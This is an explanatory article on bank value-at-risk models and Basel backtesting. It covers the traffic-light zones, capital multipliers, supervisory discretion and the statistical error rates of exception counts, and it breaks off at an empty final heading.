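# Value-at-risk backtesting and the Basel traffic-light approach

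## What is value at risk, and why do banks calculate their own?

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has only a stated small probability of exceeding over a stated period. A bank whose one-day 99% VaR is $2 million expects to lose more than $2 million on about one trading day in a hundred. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national bank supervisors agree on common rules, let banks use VaR figures from their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Supervisors then needed a way to check these models, so the Committee gave them backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with what then happened. The supervisor counts the exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeded that day's VaR forecast. Under the traffic-light approach, a low count puts the bank in a green zone, a higher count in an amber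 zone, and a very high count in a red zone. A bank outside the green zone can expect to have to hold more capital.

### The trading book and the capital behind it

A bank's trading book contains the shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) that the bank plans to resell soon or uses to hedge other trading positions. Loans it plans to keep go in a separate banking book. The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (2005), an updated text of the 1996 rules, requires banks to value trading positions at least daily. The day's profit or loss (P&L) is the change in value from one evening to the next, plus the day's dealing gains and fees. Supervisors may also look at a hypothetical P&L, which is what the bank would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged.

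Regulatory capital is the funding that supervisors count as able to absorb a bank's losses. It is mostly shareholders' equity and retained earnings, plus some debt that is repaid only after depositors and other creditors. A bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital can lose $8 and still have enough assets to cover its other obligations. The Committee's first accord, in 1988, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted for credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay. It largely left out market risk, the risk of loss from movements in market prices. Capital usually costs a bank more than deposits, so banks generally prefer a low requirement.

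### From positions to a VaR figure

Suppose a bank ends the day with $60 million in shares and $40 million in government bonds (the numbers in this example are invented). To find its VaR by historical simulation, the risk department takes the price changes of, say, the past 200 trading days and applies each day's changes to tonight's holdings, as if that day were about to happen again. On a day when shares fell 3% and bonds rose 0.5%, tonight's portfolio would have lost $1.8 million on the shares and made $0.2 million on the bonds, a net loss of $1.6 million. Repeating this for every day gives 200 simulated results, and the department sorts them. These are the five worst:

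| Rank | Shares | Bonds | P&L on tonight's portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.0% | +0.5% | −$3.4 million |
| 2 | −4.5% | +0.5% | −$2.5 million |
| 3 | −3.0% | −0.5% | −$2.0 million |
| 4 | −3.0% | +0.5% | −$1.6 million |
| 5 | −2.0% | −0.75% | −$1.5 million |

One per cent of 200 days is two days. Exactly two simulated losses are larger than $2.0 million, so $2.0 million is the one-day 99% VaR. In general, if L is the loss over the period and α the confidence level,

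VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α.

Statisticians call such a number a quantile, and this one is the 99th percentile of losses. It marks where the worst 1% of days begins but doesn't measure how bad those days are. If the worst loss in the table had been $13.4 million instead of $3.4 million, the VaR would still be $2.0 million.

Expected shortfall (ES) does respond to the size of the extreme losses, because it is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. The worst 2.5% of 200 days is five days, and the five losses in the table average $2.2 million. With the $13.4 million loss the average would be $4.2 million. As a formula,

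ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of VaR(u) for u from α to 1.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter now in force, bases the main capital calculation on expected shortfall (ES) at 97.5%, where the 1996 rules used VaR. ES is harder to check against outcomes, and the backtest still uses VaR.

A real bank runs the same procedure on thousands of positions. Many of them have no long price history, so the bank links their values to risk factors such as interest rates, exchange rates and share indices, and uses past changes in those factors instead. A bank can also use a variance-covariance model, which combines the portfolio's sensitivities with estimates of how much each risk factor moves and how closely the factors move together, or a Monte Carlo model, which revalues the portfolio under a large sample of random scenarios. The 1996 rules let each bank choose its method.

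VaR depends heavily on how much past data the bank uses. The Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) explains that a short window reacts quickly to new conditions but gives a very low VaR after a calm period, while a long window reacts late when markets turn. The Committee set a minimum of one year.

### Who makes the rules

The central-bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of large industrial economies, set up the Committee in 1975. It usually meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. At the time of the amendment, its members came from twelve countries; it now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by the Polish supervisor KNF. The Committee decides by consensus, and according to the Basel Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to putting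 its standards into domestic law by an agreed date, and they may adopt stricter rules.

In the United States, three federal agencies did this in September 1996 with a joint rule, *Risk-Based Capital Standards*, published in the Federal Register. It became compulsory in January 1998 for banks whose trading activity was at least $1 billion or a tenth of their assets. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, found that only seventeen commercial banks met those criteria at the end of 1996, but that they held nearly 98% of the trading positions of all US commercial banks.

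### Why supervisors accepted the banks' own models

The Basel Committee's April 1993 proposal contained only a standardised approach, a fixed formula written by regulators that every bank would apply to its positions. The Committee had not planned to rely on internal models, which are banks' own risk models. A bank may use its internal model for capital purposes once its supervisor has approved it.

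Banks objected that the formula gave them no reason to improve their risk measurement and too little credit for diversification. They also said it did not fit the systems they already ran, so they would have to calculate their market risk twice. In the final version of the standardised approach, a bank still adds up separate charges for interest rates, shares, currencies and commodities. For the portfolio above, that means adding a charge for the bonds to a charge for the shares, even though the bonds gained on three of the five worst days.

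Another argument for letting banks use their own models was that a large trading bank knows exactly what it holds and how each position responds to prices. No formula simple enough for every bank can use that knowledge. In the Federal Register, the American agencies agreed with commenters that a bank with significant market risk can measure it most accurately with its own model and its own detailed data, and they dropped the standardised approach to general market risk (the risk from broad market movements).

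Dimson and Marsh (1995), in *Capital Requirements for Securities Firms*, compared three regulatory methods on a large sample of British equity trading books. The portfolio approach then used in the United Kingdom systematically set larger requirements for riskier books. Their follow-up, *Stress Tests of Capital Requirements*, examined periods of equity market stress between 1985 and 1995. In those periods, the formulas that American and European regulators favoured failed to provide effective cover, and only portfolio-based methods of the VaR type provided appropriate levels of capital. This is a good argument for measuring the risk of the portfolio as a whole, but a weaker one for letting banks supply the measure, because the researchers applied the methods themselves and had no capital requirement to keep down.

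The Committee ran its own trial in the second half of 1994. Fifteen banks put the same test portfolio of about 350 positions through their models and reported a ten-day 99% VaR for the same date. The Committee called the raw results "disparate". Some of the spread came from ambiguities in entering the portfolio and from uneven treatment of options, but even after allowing for those, only slightly over half of the results were reasonably close. Much of the remaining spread came from choices over which competent modellers could differ, such as how many months of history to use or how to combine the risks of different markets. The Committee found the results reassuring enough to go ahead, but it standardised several of those choices.

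### The 1996 capital formula

Every bank using an internal model had to calculate VaR daily, at 99% confidence and for a ten-day holding period. The ten days allowed for markets in which a bank cannot sell quickly. Banks could get there by multiplying a one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, with options as a partial exception. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) then gives the requirement as the higher of two amounts:

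required capital = max(VaR of the previous day, m × average VaR of the past 60 business days), with m at least 3.

The multiplier m rises with the number of exceptions. In the example, a one-day VaR of $2.0 million becomes a ten-day VaR of about $6.3 million. If that figure has held steady for 60 days, the bank needs about $19 million of capital for a $100 million portfolio. The previous day's VaR determines the capital requirement only if it is more than three times the recent average, which Hendricks and Hirtle expected to happen rarely, if ever.

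The multiplier was the most contested part of the scheme. Some banks argued that their models were precise enough to need none, and many commenters on the American proposal wanted its minimum set at one. The Committee replied by listing what VaR models tend to miss. Large price moves are more common than the normal distribution implies ("fat tails"), volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and a figure based on end-of-day positions leaves out the risks traders take during the day.

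Better models would not have removed the need for a multiplier. Hendricks and Hirtle point out that losses should exceed even a perfectly measured ten-day 99% VaR in one ten-day period out of a hundred, or about once every four years. A banking system would be fragile if trading losses used up the capital set aside for them that often, particularly if many banks held similar positions. Hendricks and Hirtle reject the alternative of requiring VaR at a far more extreme level, such as the 99.999th percentile, because there are too few observations of such events to verify the estimate, and it would give a false sense of precision. The factor of 3 is therefore partly a judgement about how much safety to require. Banks' stress tests and trading records informed it, but no calculation in these documents shows why it should be 3 rather than, say, 2.5 or 4.

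### A model supplied by an interested party

The formula gives a bank a financial incentive to keep its VaR low, because every $1 million cut from its average ten-day VaR reduces its required capital by at least $3 million. A bank may be able to lower its VaR without falsifying anything, by choosing a different defensible assumption. Hendricks and Hirtle, using BankAmerica's annual report, give its average daily VaR for 1996 as $42 million if losses in its broad risk categories all occur together, and $18 million if the categories are uncorrelated. In 1995 the Committee had proposed that banks add up the VaRs for each category, which is the more cautious approach. The final amendment let banks use their own correlation estimates, provided that the supervisor was satisfied with how they made them.

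In its 1995 paper, the Committee warned against introducing "a bias in favour of less rigorous assumptions". It guarded against this partly by fixing some parameters and partly by setting conditions on how the bank runs the model. A risk control unit independent of the traders has to operate the model, and the bank has to use it in daily risk management as well as to calculate capital. Hendricks and Hirtle thought this second condition might bring the interests of managers and supervisors closer together, because a bank whose model understates risk would also mislead itself. That seems right up to a point, but managers can know that a figure is too low and privately allow for it.

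In July 1995, the Federal Reserve proposed a different solution in *Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, published in the Federal Register. Under this "pre-commitment" approach, a bank would choose how much capital to hold for market risk and face a penalty, such as a fine, if its cumulative trading losses over the following months exceeded that amount. The supervisor would not need to judge the bank's model. But, as the proposal acknowledged, a fine does little to deter a bank that is close to failure and will not survive to pay it. The Basel scheme still based capital on the bank's model and tied the penalty to the model's forecasting record.

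### Judging a forecast by a count

Checking that record requires a statistical test, which is a rule, chosen before looking at the data, for deciding whether to reject a claim. Here, the claim is that losses exceed the VaR forecast on 1% of days. A correct model should produce some of these days, called exceptions, so a single one doesn't show that the model is wrong. The supervisor has to decide how many exceptions are too many, and any cutoff will sometimes reject a correct model or accept a faulty one.

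A supervisor might watch a model for 100 days and reject it if it has three or more exceptions. If each day's result is independent of the others, a correct model will have three or more about 8% of the time by chance. Rejecting a correct model is a type 1 error. A model whose VaR is too low, so that losses exceed it on 3% of days, will have fewer than three exceptions, and pass, about 42% of the time. Accepting a wrong model is a type 2 error. The power of the test is the probability that it rejects a model that is wrong by a stated amount. For the model with exceptions on 3% of days, the power is about 58%.

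A more lenient rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the supervisor waits for five exceptions, the chance of rejecting the correct model falls to about 0.3%, but the chance of rejecting the bad one also falls, to 18%. Reducing both errors at once requires more data, or a test that uses more of the information in the data. At a 99% confidence level, data accumulate slowly because a correct model produces only two or three exceptions a year.

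Before the scheme began, the Federal Reserve warned in its pre-commitment proposal that backtests of a 99% limit have little power even against models that substantially underestimate losses. The Basel Committee acknowledged this limitation in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) but kept the test, because it considered a clear but imperfect framework better than relying on supervisors' judgement alone or giving banks no incentive at all.

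## How does the traffic-light test turn exceptions into capital?

Once a quarter, the supervisor counts a bank's exceptions to its one-day 99% VaR over the past twelve months and uses a table to convert the count into an addition to the multiplier. The Basel Committee proposed this addition, the "plus factor", in April 1995. The Committee reports that commenters liked the idea of rewarding models that predict well but wanted to know how it would work in practice. The 1996 backtesting framework supplied the details.

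### One-day forecasts, counted every quarter

The Basel Committee decided against testing ten-day forecasts, even though the 1996 capital formula uses a ten-day VaR, because a VaR model assumes that the portfolio stays the same for the whole period. Large trading banks often change their positions substantially within ten days, so the loss at the end reveals little about the forecast made at the start. Data would also be scarce, since a year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods.

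Backtesting one-day forecasts gives the supervisor about 250 comparisons a year, but it tests only part of what determines capital. A bank that multiplies its one-day VaR by the square root of ten to estimate ten-day VaR assumes, roughly, that losses on successive days are unrelated and that volatility stays constant. A daily backtest can't show whether those assumptions hold. The backtest and the capital calculation now differ further, because the Basel Committee bases the ES figure in the capital formula on a period of market stress, while the backtest checks a VaR estimated from current data.

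The Committee chose a quarterly count over twelve months as a compromise between using as many observations as possible and getting regular results. Consecutive counts share nine months of data, and an exception normally stays in four counts before it drops out. A bank with five exceptions in one bad week can therefore carry a higher multiplier for about a year. Because the test needs twelve months of data and the capital rules took effect at the end of 1997, the Committee expected the first formal count by the end of 1998.

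### Which profit or loss?

VaR assumes that the portfolio stays unchanged until the next evening. A bank's actual P&L also includes intraday trading results and may include fees from selling products to clients. The Basel Committee recorded banks' complaint that these items "contaminate" the comparison between VaR and P&L, and agreed that they can distort it in either direction.

The bank's one-day VaR is $2.0 million. On one day its overnight positions lose $2.2 million, but it earns $0.3 million in fees and reports a loss of $1.9 million. It records no exception, although the positions lost more than the VaR. On another day the overnight positions lose $1.5 million and the traders lose a further $0.7 million on afternoon deals. The total loss of $2.2 million is an exception, even though the positions in the model lost less than the VaR. Fees tend to arrive steadily, so they can hide a VaR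 that is persistently too low. Intraday trading usually makes the P&L more volatile and can produce exceptions that aren't evidence of a fault in the VaR calculation.

Some people in the industry suggested subtracting the average daily P&L before running the test, which is a crude way to remove steady fee income. A bank could also split its income into fees, spreads, market movements and intraday results. The cleanest solution is to use hypothetical P&L, which leaves out fees and intraday trading.

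Hypothetical P&L better tests whether the bank has calculated VaR properly, but actual P&L is closer to what the capital has to absorb. It can also reveal trading risk that a carefully calculated VaR leaves out. In 1996 the Committee urged banks to develop both tests but let national supervisors decide how much weight to give each. Two banks with identical records could therefore get different exception counts in different countries.

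The consolidated standard now in force, the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), is more definite than the earlier rules and requires banks to test against both actual and hypothetical P&L. Both figures exclude fees and commissions, but actual P&L still includes intraday trading and new deals. The bank counts the exceptions under each measure and uses the larger count. A bank with three exceptions on actual P&L and six on hypothetical P&L therefore counts as having six. A bank with four of each counts as having four, even if they fell on eight different days, and stays in the green zone.

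The Basel Committee also requires a bank to count a day as an exception if it can't calculate the P&L or the VaR, so that a system failure on a bad day doesn't lower its exception count. Every quarter, the bank updates which trading desks the bank-wide test covers, based on which have passed their own tests.

### Where the zones begin

If a model is correct and each day's result is independent of the others, the number of exceptions in 250 days follows a binomial distribution:

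P(exactly k exceptions) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probability of no exceptions at all, for example, is 0.99^250, or 8.11%. Adding up the probabilities from zero to k gives the probability of k exceptions or fewer.

The Basel Committee starts the amber zone at the first count of exceptions for which this cumulative probability reaches 95%. The probability is 89.22% for four exceptions and 95.88% for five, so the amber zone starts at five. The red zone starts at ten, the first count for which the probability reaches 99.99%. A correct model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time. This false-alarm rate is higher than 5% because the amber zone includes the boundary count of five.

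The same rule sets the boundaries for other sample sizes. Over 500 days, the amber zone would start at nine exceptions and the red zone at fifteen. Both are less than double the 250-day boundaries, because chance variation grows more slowly than the sample size.

The table shows the 1996 scheme alongside the multipliers for the bank-wide test in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The *Guidance* keeps the 1996 boundaries between the zones.

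| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Probability of this many or fewer with a correct model | Addition in 1996 | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 8.11% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 1 | 28.58% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | 54.32% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 3 | 75.81% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 4 | 89.22% | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 95.88% | 0.40 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
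| Amber | 6 | 98.63% | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 99.60% | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 99.89% | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 99.97% | 0.85 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 99.99% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Committee used three zones because no single cutoff makes both type 1 and type 2 errors rare. Very low and very high counts are fairly easy to interpret. A count from five to nine could come from a correct model or a faulty one, so the supervisor needs more information before acting.

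The current multipliers are half the old ones, to within 0.01, but they apply to ES instead of VaR, so capital has not necessarily halved. The Basel Committee requires banks to calibrate ES to a twelve-month period of stress and to use horizons of between 10 and 120 days, depending on how hard a position is to sell or hedge. Under both the old and current rules, a supervisor can also raise the multiplier if a bank falls short of the qualitative standards for risk management, however good its backtest results are.

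Many banks still work under older national or regional rules. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, banks in the European Union must apply the previous market risk framework until 1 January 2027. The European Commission has adopted temporary adjustments to the new rules for the three years after that. The Commission expects the United Kingdom to apply the new rules for internal models from 2028, and notes that the United States issued a new proposal in March 2026 without a clear starting date.

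### How the Committee sized the additions

Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, which suggests that the bank's "99%" VaR has only 98% coverage. The Basel Committee wanted the addition to be large enough to bring such a model back to the 99% standard. The size of that correction depends on how far the 99th percentile of losses lies beyond the 98th.

If daily P&L follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the 98th percentile is about 2.05 standard deviations and the 99th about 2.33. Dividing one by the other gives the Committee's ratio of 1.14, so the VaR should have been about 14% higher. The calculation for the multiplier is then

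3 × 2.33 / 2.05 ≈ 3.4,

which is an addition of about 0.40. Without rounding the percentiles first, the ratio is 1.133 and the addition 0.398. The current Basel Committee guidance contains both versions. It states the ratio as 1.14 and, a few words later, the correction for a multiplier of 1 as 1.13.

Small differences in coverage can correspond to large differences in VaR. Under the normal distribution, a model with 97% coverage has a VaR of only 1.88 standard deviations, which would have to rise by nearly 25% to give the target coverage of 99%.

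The other steps follow from the same calculation. Six exceptions imply 97.6% coverage, which requires an addition of 0.53. Seven, eight, nine and ten exceptions require additions of 0.65, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.99. The Committee's additions for six to ten exceptions are 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 1.00, so they look like the normal-distribution results with some rounding.

The additions contain almost no margin for fat tails, which is a little odd, because the Committee wrote that concern about fat tails was an important factor in choosing them. With fat tails, the 99th percentile lies further beyond the 98th, so the necessary addition is larger. Under Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed alternative to the normal, the necessary addition for five exceptions would be about 0.75, but the table allows only 0.40.

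The table is also uneven at the edge of the green zone. Four exceptions in 250 days imply 98.4% coverage, which by the same reasoning would justify adding about 0.25 to the multiplier, but the table adds nothing. The fifth exception raises the multiplier by 13%, and the sixth raises it by only another 3%. The Committee accepted this because four exceptions are quite likely even with a correct model. But for a bank that already has four, whether the next large loss falls just inside or just outside the VaR makes a large difference to its capital requirement.

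### Seven exceptions under both tables

Under the 1996 formula, the bank with a steady one-day VaR of $2.0 million needs about $19.0 million of capital if it has no more than four exceptions. With seven exceptions, the multiplier rises to 3.65 and the requirement to about $23.1 million, an increase of $4.1 million, or 21.7%.

The current formula instead multiplies the average of the bank's ES-based measure. If that average is $10 million (another invented number), the requirement is $15.0 million in the green zone. Seven exceptions raise the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.83 and the requirement to $18.3 million, an increase of 22%.

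The bank's total market risk capital would usually rise by less, because the Basel Committee adds separate amounts for default risk and for desks on the standardised approach, and the backtesting multiplier doesn't apply to them. The multiplier also has no effect when the bank's latest risk figure is higher than the multiplied 60-day average. That was unlikely with a multiplier of 3, but with a multiplier of 1.5, a sudden rise in risk of a little over 50% is enough.

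The additions to the multiplier mostly correct a capital shortfall and do little to punish it. Under the normal distribution, a model that produces seven exceptions in 250 days has a VaR about 18% below the correct figure. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.65 brings the requirement almost exactly to what a correct model would have produced. The bank held too little capital while the exceptions accumulated, but it doesn't have to make up for that period. The stronger deterrents are a possible investigation and the possible loss of permission to use the model.

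### What a supervisor may excuse

In 1996 the Basel Committee described the amber-zone additions to the multiplier as guidelines. It had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", and it knew that a correct model would sometimes have five or more exceptions. But it said the supervisor should raise the multiplier unless the bank could show that its model was fundamentally sound.

If the burden had been on supervisors, they might rarely have used the amber zone at all. A count of six or seven doesn't prove that a model is faulty, and the bank has most of the information needed to find out. It can run separate backtests for its trading units and trace a problem to one desk or one type of product. It can also test its VaR at other confidence levels, where exceptions are more frequent. The Committee told banks to document and explain every exception, and it sorted the possible explanations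 into four classes:

| Explanation | Examples | Response the Committee expected |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks basic integrity | Systems misreport an overseas office's positions; the computer divides by 250 instead of 225 | Apply the addition and have the bank correct the model; in severe cases, consider withdrawing approval |
| The model is not precise enough | It groups bonds into too few maturity bands, or omits an interest-rate spread | Apply the addition if this bank's model has the problem more often than others do |
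| Bad luck, or unexpected market behaviour | A rare chance event; higher volatility than the model forecast; markets that did not move together as expected | Accept that every VaR model will have some exceptions of this kind |
| Intraday trading | Traders changed the positions after the VaR calculation and lost money | Consider the addition, even if the VaR model is sound |

The arithmetic error in the first row shows why the explanations for exceptions matter as well as their number. If the model wrongly divides by 250 when calculating a variance, it understates volatility by about 5%. With normally distributed P&L, this raises the expected number of exceptions only from 2.5 to about 3.4 a year. A careful investigation of a single exception might reveal the mistake, which the count would seldom expose.

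Supervisors can also consider the size of a loss when deciding on an addition. Against a VaR of $2.0 million, losses of $2.1 million and $20 million each count as one exception, but the Committee regarded losses far above VaR as the greater concern, other things being equal. It also told supervisors to consider how well the bank met the qualitative standards.

Bad luck and unexpected markets are the hardest explanations to judge, because almost any exception on a sound-looking model fits the description "markets moved by more than the model predicted". The Committee was guided by whether the bank could correct the problem. It thought an addition to the capital multiplier appropriate for a correctable fault, in contrast to an outbreak of volatility that nearly all models would miss.

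That distinction can be unclear in practice. Suppose a bank estimates its VaR from several years of calm markets and then has six exceptions when volatility doubles. It can truthfully blame the markets, but it also chose a long data window that was bound to react slowly. A bank with a shorter window might have had only three exceptions. Comparing several banks over the same months would help a supervisor distinguish a market-wide surprise from a slow model, although banks also differ in what they hold.

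The Basel Committee kept this guidance for more than two decades. Its *Application guidance*, dated December 2019, still contains the four classes and the passage on the burden of proof, but the current backtesting chapters contain neither. The Committee now states that the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement in the amber zone, and the number of exceptions generally determines its size. Banks must still explain each exception in writing, but a good explanation is less likely to spare them the addition.

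The current rules specify one case in which a bank may leave an exception out of the count. Some risk factors have too few observed prices to be included in the bank's main ES calculation, so the bank holds separate capital for these "non-modellable" factors. If it can show that one of them caused an exception, it may disregard the exception, provided that the separate capital for that factor exceeds the day's loss and the supervisor doesn't object. The Basel Committee applies the same principle to individual desks and gives the example of a desk with a VaR of €1 million that loses €1.5 million. Separate capital of €0.8 million would cover the €0.5 million by which the loss exceeded VaR, but the desk must still count the exception because the capital has to exceed the whole €1.5 million.

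### The red zone and regime shifts

At ten exceptions, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. In 1996, the Basel Committee instructed supervisors to raise the multiplier from 3 to 4 automatically, investigate why there were so many exceptions, and make the bank start improving the model at once. The Committee's justification was that a correct model is unlikely to produce ten independent exceptions in 250 days. Under the current rules, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier to 2 or may stop the bank from using the model.

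The argument depends on the exceptions being independent. In a major regime shift, when volatilities and correlations change abruptly across markets, a previously accurate model can have many exceptions within a few weeks. Because these exceptions share a cause, they are much weaker evidence against the model than the same number of unrelated ones would be. The Committee allowed for this in 1996 by letting supervisors require a bank to update its model for the new conditions as quickly as possible while still following its normal update procedures.

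The Basel Committee said that supervisors should use this allowance only in the most extraordinary circumstances, and repeated that it was committed to an automatic increase in the red zone. There is good reason to be strict. A common cause may excuse the people who built the model, but the VaR is still wrong, and the bank calculates capital from forecasts that are too low until the model catches up. But an automatic increase raises the requirement just after the bank has taken a series of large losses, when new capital may be hard to find. Updating the model also raises the requirement, but only as far as the new conditions justify.

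The allowance is narrower today. Under the Basel Committee's current standard, if accurate desk-level models at several banks have many exceptions at once, for instance during severe cross-border market stress, supervisors may let the affected desks keep using their internal models while the banks update them. They may do this only in "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances", and the provision gives no relief from the bank-wide multiplier.

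## How often does the exception count give the wrong verdict?

A bank with a correct 99% VaR model falls outside the green zone in 10.8% of years, while a bank whose model's true coverage is only 98% remains in the green zone in 43.9% of years. Both figures come from an error table that the Basel Committee published with the 1996 framework and still includes in its current guidance.

### Error rates over 250 days

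The binomial formula for a correct model also works for a faulty one if p, the model's true daily chance of an exception, replaces 0.01. The formula assumes that the days are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Any particular sequence of 250 days with k exceptions therefore has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k), and multiplying this by the number of such sequences, C(250, k), gives the probability of exactly k exceptions.

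If exceptions are independent, a correct model with 99% coverage has a 6.7% chance of producing exactly five exceptions in 250 days. A faulty model with 98% coverage has a 17.7% chance. Five exceptions are therefore about 2.7 times as likely with the faulty model, which makes them some evidence against a model but far from proof.

Adding up the probabilities within each zone gives the following results:

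| True coverage | Expected exceptions a year | Green (0 to 4) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.025% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The exception count is good at detecting models whose coverage is far too low. A model with 95% coverage almost always falls outside the green zone and usually falls in the red zone. But a model with 98% coverage, which produces twice as many exceptions as it should, falls in the red zone in only 3% of years. The Basel Committee writes that accepting green-zone results carries "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". That is true for models with 95% or 96% coverage but, according to the Committee's own table, not for those with 98%.

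Raising the cutoff rejects fewer correct models but accepts more inaccurate ones, and lowering it does the opposite. A supervisor who rejected models at seven or more exceptions would reject a correct model in 1.4% of years, but would accept a 98% model in 76.4% of years and a 97% model in 37.5%. Rejecting at three or more would catch most 98% models, but would also reject 45.7% of correct ones. At every possible cutoff, the rate of rejecting a correct model and the rate of accepting a 98% model add up to more than 50%, compared with 100% for a supervisor who ignored the data and tossed a coin.

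Banks with correct models probably face more false alarms than the table implies. The supervisor counts exceptions every quarter, so a bank has four chances a year to leave the green zone. Under the current rules, the bank also counts exceptions on actual and hypothetical P&L separately and uses the larger number. The false-alarm rate at each quarterly review would stay at 10.8% if both kinds of exception always fell on the same days, and would be 20.4% if they were unrelated. Even at 10.8%, a correct model has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in ten separate one-year counts.

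The meaning of an amber result also depends on how common faulty models are. If 900 of 1,000 banks have correct models and the other 100 have models with 97% coverage, about 97 of the correct models and 65 of the faulty ones fall in the amber zone in an average year. So 60% of the amber banks have correct models. About 22 faulty models fall in the red zone, almost always with no correct ones among them. The other 13 faulty models stay green, along with some 800 correct ones. These proportions support the Committee's decision to treat ten exceptions as near-proof of a fault and to ask for more information at five.

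### What a missed fault costs

Under the normal distribution, a 99% VaR is nearly 25% larger than a 97% VaR, and the capital requirement differs by the same proportion. A bank whose correct one-day VaR is $2.0 million should hold $19.0 million under the 1996 formula. With a 97% model, it would report a VaR of about $1.6 million and hold $15.3 million. In the 12.8% of years when such a model stays in the green zone, the bank faces no increase in its requirement and remains $3.6 million short.

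Fat tails make the capital shortfall larger. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Board, calculates that a bank reporting a 97% VaR instead of a 99% one holds about 20% too little capital if its P&L is normally distributed, and 27% too little if its P&L follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. With the t distribution, the bank in the example would hold only about $14 million, and its VaR would have to rise by more than a third to reach the right level. The number of exceptions would be the same under both distributions, because it depends only on coverage.

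A false alarm is cheaper. If the same bank has a correct model but an unlucky year with five exceptions, its capital requirement rises from $19.0 million to $21.5 million until the exceptions drop out of the count.

### Kupiec's likelihood-ratio test

The best-known formal test of an exception count comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares the probability of the observed count at two exception rates, the rate that actually occurred and the rate that the model claims. For x exceptions in T days and a claimed rate p, the statistic is

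LR = 2 × ln{ [(x/T)^x × (1 − x/T)^(T − x)] / [p^x × (1 − p)^(T − x)] }.

If the observed rate equals the claimed rate p, the two probabilities are the same and LR is zero. LR grows as the observed rate moves away from p in either direction. When the model is correct and T is large, LR roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. A supervisor who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms therefore rejects the model when LR is above 3.84.

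Six exceptions in 250 days are an observed rate of 2.4%, so

LR = 2 × [6 × ln(0.024/0.01) + 244 × ln(0.976/0.99)] = 2 × (5.25 − 3.48) ≈ 3.56.

This is just under 3.84, so the test doesn't reject the model. With seven exceptions, LR is 5.50 and the test rejects it. The Basel table is stricter, because it raises the multiplier at five exceptions, where LR is only 1.96.

Kupiec's test also rejects models with too few exceptions, because a VaR that is too high is inaccurate too. As Campbell points out, the formula breaks down when there are no exceptions, because it then contains the logarithm of zero. Under the usual convention that 0 × ln 0 is zero, LR is 5.03 and the test rejects the model as too cautious. A correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%, so the test rejects it in 9.5% of years, nearly double the intended 5%. The chi-squared approximation is poor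 when the expected count is only 2.5. Lopez avoided this problem in the San Francisco Fed paper *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models* (1999) by using simulation to find the cutoffs.

Campbell cites Kupiec's finding that a test has a 65% chance of detecting a model with 97% coverage using one year of data, and roughly a 90% chance using two. Campbell puts the one-year cutoff at eight exceptions in 255 days, but this seems to be a slip, because the binomial formula gives a power of 65% for a cutoff of seven and only 50% for a cutoff of eight.

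A cleverer formula would not help much. Lopez describes the likelihood-ratio test as the most powerful available for a given number of days, so the weakness lies in how little a year's count can reveal. Campbell measured this by simulating 1,000 one-year histories in which volatility rose and fell as it does in real markets, and applying Kupiec's test to several faulty models:

| Fault in the VaR | Share of years in which Kupiec's test rejected the model |
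|---|---|
| 5% too low every day | 6.3% |
| 10% too low every day | 19.4% |
| 15% too low every day | 43.8% |
| 20% too low every day | 69.0% |
| Assumes constant volatility | 25.5% |
| Historical simulation with one year of data | 11.8% |

A bank could therefore cut its VaR and its capital by 10% and still pass this test in about four years out of five. The last row also matters because historical simulation is common and one year of data is the regulatory minimum. VaR from this method reacts slowly when volatility changes, but the test failed to reject it in about 88% of years.

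### How many days would be enough?

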